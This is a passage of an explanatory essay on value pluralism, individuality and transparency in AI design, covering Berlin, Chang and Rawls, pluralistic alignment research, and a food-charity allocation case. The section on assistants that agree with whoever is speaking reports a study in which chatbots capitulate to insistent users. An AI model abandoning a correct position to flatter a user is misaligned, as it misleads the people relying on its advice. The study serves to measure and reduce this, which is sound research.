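# Plural values and individual expression in the design of AI systems

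## Value pluralism, individual expression and transparency: the ideas involved

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not all reduce to one. Liberty and equality are a standard example. A society can often get more of one only by accepting less of the other, and neither is merely a means to the other. Philosophers developed the view as an account of ethics, and some liberals have used it to argue for toleration. It matters for AI because a single chatbot may answer questions about religion, child-rearing or euthanasia for people with opposed convictions, and its developers must either decide how it will respond to all of them or leave that to chance.

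Value pluralism is related to two other concerns, individual expression and transparency. People want to speak and live in their own way, and a system that drafts their letters or picks their reading can help or hinder that. They may also want to know how the system arrived at its output, which becomes harder to tell once the system adapts to each person.

### Berlin's case against a single master value

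Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, gave the best-known statement of value pluralism at the end of a 1958 lecture. The lecture remains his most discussed and contested text, according to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*. In it, Berlin argues against monism, the belief that all other goods get their worth from one master value. For example, a utilitarian who holds that only happiness matters in itself is a monist, and values friendship and knowledge only so far as they make people happy.

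Joshua Cherniss and Henry Hardy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin, divide monism as he understood it into three claims: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers are compatible. Berlin rejected all three, the last most forcefully. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty* (1958), an extract from the lecture, he wrote that ordinary experience presents people with "choices between ends equally ultimate", where realising some means sacrificing others. He also objected to monism on political grounds. If there is one right answer to how people should live, those who know it have a claim to command those who do not, and in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), Berlin thought that no one had ever offered a better excuse for despotism.

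Elinor Mason explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) that almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable, but monists think one basic value explains why and pluralists disagree. Pluralists such as Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker point to regret. Someone who rightly puts justice before a friendship may still feel that she has lost something of moral worth, which would be odd if she had only exchanged less of a thing for more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka defended monism with the example of a choice between giving five units of pleasure to A and ten to B. Giving ten to B is better, but it still makes sense to regret that A gets nothing. Mason replies that a monist can feel sorry for A but cannot count a moral loss, because monism values pleasure equally whoever has it. She calls the result an impasse. AI designers need not wait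 for philosophers to resolve it, because a chatbot's users disagree about what the basic value is, even if there is one.

Berlin distinguished pluralism from relativism, the view that no value is valid beyond the culture that holds it, though people often confuse the two. The relativist in his 1998 essay treats the choice between kindness and concentration camps as a matter of taste, like taking coffee with or without milk. Berlin held that human values are objective and limited in number ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that a person with enough imagination can see why somebody else pursues a value that she does not. He did not think that understanding a value meant approving of it. He found Nazi values detestable and thought that people had to fight them, by war if need be, but he could see how someone fed enough falsehood might come to hold them.

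Cherniss and Hardy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think the charge of relativism is harder to answer than Berlin supposed. He described values as both human creations and objective, but did not make clear what makes them objective. It is also unclear why differences of taste should be hard to understand, since a person who takes milk can understand that someone else does not. Still, the distinction between pluralism and relativism is useful in design because it affects what a system refuses to do. A pluralist can build a system that presents several defensible views on euthanasia but declines to present slavery as one more option. A consistent relativist could justify that refusal only by appealing to what local users accept.

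Pluralism is also a claim about values themselves, not just the observation that people disagree. A monist can accept any amount of disagreement that arises because someone has the facts wrong. The pluralist's claim would hold even if everyone agreed, because they would still have to choose between mercy and justice when sentencing a thief. Berlin (1969) begins *Two Concepts of Liberty* by remarking that when people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and that these are technical questions that experts or machines could settle. When ends conflict, people have to choose between them, and better engineering will not settle that choice.

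### A choice that no calculation settles

Values can conflict within one person as well as within a society. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) described a student who asked his advice during the Second World War. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother, who lived alone with him, had no other consolation. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French, the forces that carried on the war from abroad. Staying would certainly help his mother, while leaving might help a whole nation, though he might also end up in a Spanish camp or at a desk filling in forms, and achieve nothing.

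Sartre argued that none of the usual sources of help could settle the young man's choice. Christian doctrine tells him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but not who the neighbour is or which road is harder. Kant's principle is to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but if he stays he risks using the soldiers who fight on his behalf, and if he goes he risks using his mother. He can't rely on his feelings either, because he can find out how much he loves his mother only by staying with her. He could ask an adviser, but he would choose one knowing more or less what to expect, since a priest in the Resistance would advise him differently from a priest who collaborated. Anyone who now chooses among chatbots also knows more or less what advice to expect from each.

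Better information would reduce the student's problem but not remove it. Even if he were certain to reach the front, he would still have to weigh devotion to one person against a cause that millions shared, and no estimate of the odds determines how much weight each deserves. Sartre went further than pluralism. He thought that no values existed before choice, and told the student to "choose, that is to say, invent". On Berlin's view, both claims on the student are real before he chooses, so he loses something whichever he picks.

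### Incommensurability and parity

Two values or options are incommensurable when there is no common scale for ranking them or trading them off. Some philosophers use "incomparable" as a synonym, but the word is more useful for the stronger claim that no comparison of any kind holds between the two.

The usual argument that incommensurable options exist is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with a case from Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer (L) and one as a clarinettist (C).

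1. L is neither better nor worse than C.
2. L+, the same legal career with slightly better pay, is better than L.
3. L+ is still not better than C.

If L and C were exactly equal in value, anything better than L, including L+, would also be better than C. But by step 3, L+ is not better than C. So L and C are not equal, and step 1 already rules out the other two possibilities.

Philosophers disagree about what this proves. Some think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that people cannot tell. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that L and C are a borderline case. Raz accepted the result and concluded that the two careers cannot be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argued that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways in which two things can compare. They may also be "on a par": neither is better,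 and they are not equal, but they are still comparable. Typically each is better in some respects, and the two are similar in overall value.

Chang argues for a fourth relation by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and small-improvement reasoning suggests that they are not equally creative either. She then considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang assumes that a small difference in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. Applied at each step from the last sculptor back to the first, this assumption implies that every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. If the two are comparable and none of the three familiar relations holds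 between them, there must be a fourth.

Critics have noticed that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and they suspect that vague words cause both puzzles. Chang saw the resemblance too, but argued that her cases are not borderline ones. The dispute is unresolved, and Broome's side also has a weakness, a principle about comparatives to which other philosophers have produced many counterexamples.

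Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a coin toss is permissible when options are incomparable or when one is unsure how they compare, but never when they are on a par. When options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, and the commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. Interviewed in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she likened an AI that ranks such options to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. The career may be a good one, but a child who always complies becomes the person her parents wanted and gives up some of her own agency. Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and hand them back to people.

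She also contends that current designs leave no room for such choices. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) similarly argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options. This criticism applies most clearly to a system that gives every option a single number, because two numbers must either be equal or differ in size. It applies less clearly to a chatbot, which can write that law and music each have their merits and that the choice belongs to the user, though whether it does so in the right cases depends on its training. The practical advice can be followed before philosophers agree about parity, because a confident ranking of L above C goes beyond what anyone knows on any of the four readings.

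### Whether pluralism gives any guidance

The standard objection to pluralism is that if two values have no common measure, a person who must choose between them either makes up a ranking or has none, so she has no reason for her choice in either case. Williams thought this objection baselessly assumed that rationally weighing two considerations requires a third consideration they share. People who commission a building, for example, weigh beauty against cost without measuring both on a common scale.

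That shows that people do choose between plural values, but not how. Many pluralists, including Thomas Nagel, appeal to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what a case requires without deriving it from a rule. Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this comes close to magical vision unless somebody explains how the judgement works. Stocker suggested more concretely that we can compare an afternoon on the beach with an afternoon of philosophy by asking which would make the day better spent. The danger is that "a day well spent" turns out to be a master value under another name. Raz held that reasons often only make several options eligible, and the person then just chooses one. His account works for choosing between a banana and a pear, but less well for a moral choice in which somebody has lost out.

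Berlin accepted that some conflicts have no solution, but he did not think this left people helpless. Cherniss and Hardy report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, for Berlin, the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. Beyond that, people look for compromises, and almost everything depends on the concrete situation. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, likewise judged that real moral dilemmas pose no serious threat to practical reason. These replies show that a person can choose sensibly without a formula, which is enough for someone deciding about her own life. Building a system for strangers is harder, because people who never agreed to the judgements built into it will live with the results.

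### Reasonable disagreement and individuality

The American philosopher John Rawls took up the political form of that difficulty in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that people who can think and speak freely will hold different "comprehensive doctrines", religious or philosophical outlooks that cover most of life, and that many of these will be reasonable but incompatible. Reasonable people, in his sense, may be mistaken, but they are willing to live with others on fair terms. They also accept that careful thinkers can reach different conclusions, because the evidence on hard questions is mixed and people's experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Only a state that used force could keep everyone to one doctrine. Rawls concluded that the basic rules of a society should rest on reasons its citizens can share despite their different doctrines.

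Rawls's idea of reasonable disagreement does not depend on Berlin being right about value pluralism. A devout Catholic and a strict utilitarian may each believe in a single highest good and still be reasonable in Rawls's sense. Philosophers also dispute whether pluralism supports liberalism. Berlin saw a natural affinity between the two, whereas John Gray accepted pluralism and concluded that liberalism is one way of life among others, with no universal authority. Gray's argument is awkward for anyone who hopes to build an AI system that imposes no standard. A rule such as "present every reasonable view fairly" is itself a liberal standard, and somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable.

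Concern for individual expression has an older source in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), whose third chapter defends individuality as an element of well-being. Mill compared human nature to a tree that has to grow according to its own inward forces, rather than a machine built to a model. He argued that people who simply follow custom get no practice in choosing, so their judgement weakens from disuse. He also argued that people differ so much that the same way of life can help one person and hinder another. In his view, society benefits from this variety too, because nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good and people find out through "experiments in living". Mill thought society should use compulsion only to prevent harm to others, and he feared the pressure of public opinion at least as much as the law.

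Part of Mill's case would stand even if there were one best way to live, because someone who copied it from a book would still have missed the exercise of choosing it. Good help from an AI system can raise the same difficulty. A chatbot may draft a better letter than the sender would have written, but the letter may be less her own.

Berlin shared Mill's attachment to liberty but treated it as one value among several. In a 1962 interview, reproduced by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, he gave two reasons for limiting liberty. People need other things, such as security and peace, and one person's freedom can destroy another's: "freedom for the pike means death to the carp". He also thought the taste for variety was surprisingly recent. Before the eighteenth century, he wrote, nobody could have accepted that a society with many opinions was better than one with a single opinion.

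### Chatbots: values, personalisation and explanation

A chatbot has values at least in the thin sense that it reliably leans towards some answers over others. This leaning has several sources. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, passes on attitudes and turns of phrase that are common in the text. Developers then collect preference data, records of which of several AI replies people preferred, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. They train the chatbot further so that its replies score higher, but a single score tends to average over people who disagree. Many developers also write a rulebook, a published description of how their models should behave, and use it to produce or grade training examples. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its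 model Claude are two such rulebooks. Finally, the chatbot responds to instructions, both standing ones from a company that builds a product on the model and whatever the user types. Its default is how it behaves when the user has not set or asked for anything special.

Personalisation means adapting a system's output to what one user has told it, or to what it has stored or inferred about her. A user may say that she is vegetarian, the system may store that for next month's recipes, or it may infer her age from her spelling. She can easily correct what she said, but may never learn of the inference about her age. Personalisation can serve individuality in Mill's sense, since it lets people depart from the default. It does not by itself make a system pluralist, because a chatbot can adapt to each user by repeating her own opinions and never showing her a different view.

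Transparency means showing users, auditors or the public how a system works or makes decisions. These audiences want different information. Citizens can use a published rulebook to debate the values a developer has chosen, but a user cannot learn from it why she received a particular answer. For that she needs an explanation, an account of why the system produced that output rather than another.

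An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, rather than just a plausible reason for it. Suppose a chatbot has a stored note that a user has young children. She asks which of two job offers to take, and it recommends the one nearer her home, citing the shorter commute. One can test this explanation by changing the inputs. If making the commutes equal doesn't change the recommendation but deleting the note does, then the note caused the recommendation and the explanation was unfaithful. A chatbot produces explanations the same way it produces other text, so a fluent explanation is no evidence that it would pass such a test.

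An explanation can be faithful without being a justification. If the two jobs are on a par, something still led the system to favour one, perhaps a salary figure or a phrase in its standing instructions. A faithful explanation would name that cause, but the cause would not make that job the better one, and the user would still have to choose.

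## What it means for an AI system to be pluralist

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her 84-year-old father into a care home. He has started having falls, but he wants to stay at home. She works full time, and her brother lives abroad. A doctor can estimate the risk of another fall, but no expert can tell her how much her father's wish should count against his safety, or how much of her own life a daughter owes a parent. People who agree on the medical facts still give different answers.

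A developer who wants the chatbot to respect those differences could aim for several kinds of pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, and later researchers have built on these terms.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Under Overton pluralism, a model's response to a contested question includes every reasonable answer, either as a list or combined in one text. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here, the window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They count it as correct, rather than merely reasonable, if someone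 can conclusively verify it or nearly everyone accepts it.

If the daughter asks about her father, such a chatbot might explain that many people think children should care for their parents at home, that others put safety and skilled nursing first, and that others think a man who can still make decisions should make this one. It might add that her job and health matter too. It would state the risk of falling as a fact rather than a view. The daughter would learn about more views but get no recommendation. The list could also mislead her, because it may give a view held by one person in fifty as much space as one held by half the country. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each answer has, though they noted that language models at the time struggled to do this.

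Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective or set of values when asked to. The model receives a question and an attribute, such as a moral outlook or a culture, and its response has to follow from that attribute or at least be consistent with it. The daughter might say that her family has always put independence first and ask for advice on that basis, or she might ask what a Confucian view of filial duty implies. The chatbot has to represent the perspective accurately, not just change its answer when the perspective changes. Broad labels make this difficult. A chatbot told to answer "as a Catholic" may give a stereotyped answer, even though Catholics disagree about care homes. Developers also have to decide which perspectives the model will refuse to adopt.

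Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Suppose that half the adults in a country would tell the daughter to keep her father at home, 30% would choose the care home, and 20% would let him decide. A distributionally pluralist model, asked the same question a hundred times, would give those answers about 50, 30 and 20 times. This is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for one. It is a strange way to give advice, because each person who asks gets one answer, chosen at random in proportion to its popularity. Ruth Chang's objection to tossing a coin between options that are on a par also applies to a weighted coin. The model would also repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless its developer screened that opinion out. For most open-ended questions, nobody has measured how common each answer is.

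A single model may be unable to do all three. A response that carefully sets out four views of the father's situation scores well on Overton pluralism but badly on distributional pluralism, because few members of the public would answer that way. Sorensen and colleagues therefore treat the definitions as suited to different uses. For the daughter, covering the views is a sensible default, and steering the response toward her values makes sense once she has said what they are.

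### Whose judgements count

A developer who has chosen one of these aims must also choose a reference group, the people whose judgements decide whether the system counts as pluralist. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of research up to October 2026, argues that a claim of pluralism has no testable meaning until someone names that group. It may be a whole population, a country or region compared with others, or a subgroup defined by a trait such as age or religion. The same survey data can be used to test a model against any of these groups, and the model can succeed with one while failing with another.

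Their numerical example shows how badly it can fail. Two groups each make up half of a population and answer a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose option A, in the second 20% do, and the model reverses them. Applied to the care home, with invented groups, the figures look like this:

| Group | Share of population | People who favour the care home | Model's answers that favour it |
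|---|---|---|---|
| Have nursed a parent at home | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Have never done so | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The human total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the model's total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. The distance is 0 over the whole population but ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6 within each group. An auditor who looked only at the total would pass the model, but a user who mentioned that she had nursed her mother at home would get the answers typical of people who had never done so.

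Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility and do not report finding it in a real system. Checking the subgroups too is an obvious precaution, but narrow subgroups soon have too few respondents. A national survey of thousands may include only a handful of Hindu women over 70. A model fitted to that handful may learn differences that come from chance, and then attribute the opinions of those few to every Hindu woman over 70.

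Researchers have not studied much of this area. Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 stated both a pluralist aim and a reference group of real people. Some pursued more than one combination, so there are 38 pairings of an aim with a type of group: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. All four Overton pairings concern a whole population. The survey found no eligible work on whether a model covers the range of views within a particular subgroup, such as disabled people's differing views on residential care.

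Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from pluralism by what counts as success. Personalisation succeeds if the response suits one individual, whereas pluralism concerns how a system represents many people's differing preferences or keeps them available. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other, since a chatbot that reproduced national opinion perfectly could still give the daughter advice that did not fit her life.

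### Assistants that agree with whoever is speaking

A chatbot that agrees with everybody can look pluralist. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether their father should move to a care home. The chatbot supports the sister when she leans towards the move, and the next day it supports the brother when he says their father should stay where he is. The two conversations together represent both views, but the chatbot has shown neither sibling the other's. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that it defeats pluralism even in a model whose answers, taken together, exactly match the views of a population. The paper attributes sycophancy partly to preference data, since people sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection.

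They propose that a pluralist conversation needs what they call scoping, signalling and repair. Scoping means marking a view as partial and giving a real reason rather than a stock disclaimer. Signalling means naming the opposing view or the contrary evidence. Repair means changing position only in response to a new argument, new evidence or a value that had not come up before. For example, the chatbot may change its position if the brother mentions that a neighbour, a retired nurse, has offered to visit every day, but it should not do so because he crossly repeats himself.

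This is measured by how a model responds when a user insists without adding anything new. Each response gets 0 or 1 for scoping, 0 or 1 for signalling, and 0, ½ or 1 for repair, with the full 1 for standing firm and saying why. The three numbers are multiplied, so a response that lacks any one element scores 0, and the results are averaged to give a final score between 0 and 1.

They tested the measure on 198 scripted conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o, both since overtaken by newer models. Three coders from outside the research team judged the responses. Claude moved towards the insistent user's position in 73% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. The coders judged 18% of Claude's changes of position principled and 49% plain capitulation; for GPT-4o, the figures were 11% and 62%. Claude's average score was 0.21 and GPT-4o's was 0.14. Both models did best when the user's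 claim could be checked against facts, and worst on personal and professional matters, which include the care home case.

The study is small and its prompts were written to apply pressure, so it does not show how often chatbots capitulate in ordinary use. In a third of the prompts the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view was not obviously a fault. The coders also had to record capitulation whenever the reason for a change was unclear, which probably inflated the count somewhat. Even so, the study identifies something that counting views across many conversations would miss, and a developer can test for it by asking the same question as the daughter and as the brother and comparing the answers.

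### Fair principles instead of true values

Sorensen and colleagues describe what a pluralist system does but leave open who has the right to decide how it behaves. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, started from that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Every leading theory either has implications that most people find hard to accept or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone found the true theory, Rawls's point about reasonable disagreement would still apply, because evidence and argument would not persuade everyone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who remained unconvinced, which Gabriel thinks could amount to domination.

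He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their different moral beliefs. One route is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights reduce suffering. Rights would rule out some answers to the daughter, such as advice to lock her father in his room, but would not settle whether she should choose the care home. Gabriel recognizes this as a general difficulty, since rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

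Another route is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone choosing rules for a care-advice chatbot would not know whether she would be the father, the daughter or an underpaid care worker. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and to endorse them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference, rather than political views or attitudes to risk.

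That is good evidence that the procedure makes people less partial. It does not show that the chosen principle can guide a chatbot, because someone still has to decide whether a frail man who would lose his home is worse off than a daughter who is close to collapse. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that all rule-based approaches have this problem, because general principles rarely determine how they should be applied. He cites recent findings that in much preference data the stated principles either conflict or favour neither response. Some of a system's values therefore appear only in how it handles real requests, and an auditor reading the principles would not see them.

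In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue against two common goals for AI: doing what the user intends, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They think that neither gives enough guidance when several people are involved, and that both leave out the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. In the care home example, the daughter is the user, but the advice may determine where her father lives, and he has no part in the conversation. A chatbot could satisfy her completely, and cover every view she might hold, without considering what it owes him. Gabriel and Keeling want the principles for such cases to come from fair processes, but people following a fair process might not choose Overton pluralism. They might agree that a care-advice chatbot should always urge families to ask the parent first, even though some reasonable people disagree.

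### Asking people what they value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that most systems go wrong earlier, by recording preferences, which mix values with much else. A record that the daughter chose the care home looks the same whether she judged it best for her father, gave in to her brother or was too tired to keep looking. The record also leaves out reasons, so a disagreement that two people could have settled by discussing their reasons looks like a difference of taste. A rulebook states values in plain language, but a phrase such as "respect autonomy" can mean almost anything.

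They propose "thick models of value", which record what someone cares about, why, and how it relates to her other values. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

The most developed trial came earlier, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The paper uses a definition borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is open and that is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

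The study recruited 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. The procedure had three steps.

1. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to. If she began with a slogan, it asked about choices in her own life. It then summarised her answers on a "values card".
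2. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second.
3. The links formed a network, the "moral graph". The researchers ranked the values in it with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value did well if people judged it wiser than values that had themselves beaten others.

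The resulting graph contained 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked first. On abortion, a value contributed by a woman who had considered having one rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers just counted votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though the evidence comes from very few cases.

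Participants judged it wiser for a chatbot to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, a finding that bears directly on Overton pluralism. On that view, a good response to the daughter would begin by asking what she notices when she imagines her father in each place.

Some of the agreement may reflect GPT-4's storytelling, since it wrote the stories so that each change of value looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also hold that most conflicts between values are illusory and disappear once people look beneath the slogans or separate the contexts. When a conflict remained, about 4% of the time, they left it out of the graph. Berlin would have expected real conflicts to be common, and the method is not a neutral test of the two views because it is designed to turn disagreements into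 steps towards wisdom.

### Norms that differ by setting

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that shared values are the right goal. In their view, people live together despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, not because they share some deep aim that everyone would accept if they understood one another. The most important of these ways is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which people maintain through everyday approval and disapproval. Trying to align everyone's values may do more harm than good, because one group may impose its values on the rest.

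What is appropriate depends on the setting and one's role in it. A comedy-writing assistant may say things that a customer-service assistant may not. A hospital's chatbot might properly explain the father's discharge options and stop there, while a companion app that the daughter has used for years might ask whether she is sleeping. Within a family, what is appropriate depends on shared history rather than the general norms that apply among strangers. If the daughter once promised her father that he would never go into a home, that changes what counts as a decent answer, and no survey of the public would reveal her promise.

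This account avoids the search for one list of values and explains why the same response can be right in one product and wrong in another. Its weakness is that a norm can be widely enforced and still be bad, as Leibo and colleagues accept. In a community where everyone expects the daughter and never the son to give up work, a chatbot that only followed local norms would tell her to resign. Gabriel argues for looking beyond local agreement because a society's support for a practice does not show that the practice is acceptable. Some limit has to come from outside the local norms, which brings back the problem of who sets it.

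### Who chose the method

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, argues more generally in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* that projects calling themselves pluralist or collective can move beyond the developer's own values and still be "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect". Her framework, COMAL, names five things that such a project has to decide or defend: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. In a talk of the same title, she groups these into two tiers. The first covers developers' decisions about what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them. The second covers the assumptions, usually unstated, about what makes each decision legitimate.

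The moral graph is a useful test, because its makers explained their choices more fully than most.

| COMAL heading | What has to be decided | What Klingefjord and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as a value | Criteria of choice that matter for their own sake |
| Origin | Whose values to collect | 500 Americans recruited online |
| Measurement | How to record them | An interview with GPT-4 that ends in a values card |
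| Aggregation | How to combine them | Majority judgements about wisdom, ranked by PageRank |
| Legitimacy | What justifies these choices | Endorsement by the people the model affects |

The researchers made all these choices before the first participant arrived. A different choice in any row might have produced a different graph, and the participants approved only the version they saw. The 500 Americans also cannot consent on behalf of a user in Lagos. Kasirzadeh warns in the talk of "pluralistic washings", in which a project adds a few perspectives and avoids the hard questions about democracy.

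Her standard can be too demanding, though. No institution justifies every choice of method to everyone it affects, and even an election rests on earlier decisions about who may vote and how to count the votes. Her argument implies a more modest demand, that developers say what they chose under each heading and why, so that others can object.

### Whether pluralism is one more standard

All these proposals face the objection that pluralism is itself a standard, which somebody imposes on people who do not share it. Suppose that 15% of a country's adults think that a daughter should give up her job to care for a parent but a son need not. An Overton-pluralist chatbot has to include this view if "large parts of the population" means at least 10%, but leaves it out if the phrase means at least 20%. Somebody has to choose this threshold and decide whom to survey, since surveying only people over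 70 might change the figure. A developer may also exclude the view as sexist, however many people hold it.

Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral". The other accounts also start from commitments that some people reject. Gabriel's fair principles assume that people are free and equal, which believers in natural hierarchy deny. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from social pressure, so somebody has to judge, for example, whether a daughter obeys her father because of her faith or because she fears him.

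Being pluralist about the standard itself does not help either. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that their own measure depends on what the coders regard as a good reason. Some judges would accept only published evidence, while others would accept lived experience or the teaching of elders. They suggest using a panel with a range of outlooks, reporting a separate score for each outlook, or matching the judges to the population that will use the system. Any of these would show how much the result depends on the judges. But somebody still has to choose the panel, list the outlooks or define the population, and that choice raises the same problem.

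The objection works against anyone who promises a neutral chatbot, but it does not show that all standards impose equally. A chatbot that tells every family to choose the care home leaves less room for disagreement than one that explains the main views and lets the family decide, though both apply a standard. A devout family and a secular one can both use the second chatbot, even if each would prefer firmer advice. A pluralist in Berlin's sense is not neutral, and can defend excluding a view without claiming that a poll decided it.

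If somebody must draw the line, it matters whether other people can see and challenge it. AI ethics researchers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles, according to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary by their research group, MINT. They concluded that none of these methods gives enough justification or political legitimacy to a system's answers on questions where reasonable people disagree. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) propose spending less effort on involving people in training and more on holding AI accountable to the people it affects.

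Their model is the unelected official, such as a public health officer. These officers often make controversial decisions, and people usually have good reason to accept them, because elected bodies oversee the officers indirectly and the officers can give reasons that others may contest. In the care home case, a developer would have to publish where it drew the line on views about daughters and sons, explain why, and give people who object some way to get it changed. This would not satisfy everyone, and it works best inside a single democracy. A daughter in Nairobi who uses an American company's chatbot can read the reasons, but she can't vote for the legislature that oversees the company.

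## A food charity's algorithm in which each stakeholder's model votes

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes food that shops and canteens cannot use and sends it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. A staff dispatcher picks an organisation for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. The choice involves a modest conflict of values. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest organisation may not be the neediest.

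From 2017, researchers based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the charity on an algorithm to recommend recipients. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes how the researchers helped the people involved build models of their own views, which then voted on each donation. The researchers did not set the balance between need and distance themselves.

The charity also had practical reasons for wanting an algorithm. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. Nobody had intended this imbalance; dispatchers tended to remember and pick organisations they had used recently.

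### Who took part

The study lasted a year and began with 23 participants, with a couple who took part together counted as one. Three were on the charity's staff, eight worked for recipient organisations, six were volunteer drivers and six worked for donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white. Fifteen completed every individual session.

Lee and colleagues did not include the people who ate the food in the reference group, mainly because these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented the clients' interests instead. This is a serious gap, because the clients depend most on where the food goes. The researchers planned to include them in a later version.

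### Two models of each person's views

An earlier study, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had examined what the charity's stakeholders thought mattered in a fair allocation. The researchers used it to choose eight factors: travel time, the number of clients an organisation served, its clients' access to fresh food, local income, local poverty, the time since its last donation, its recent donation total, and the type of food. They left out an organisation's type and address, which might have hinted at its clients' race or age and invited prejudice.

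Each participant who stayed to the end then went through these steps.

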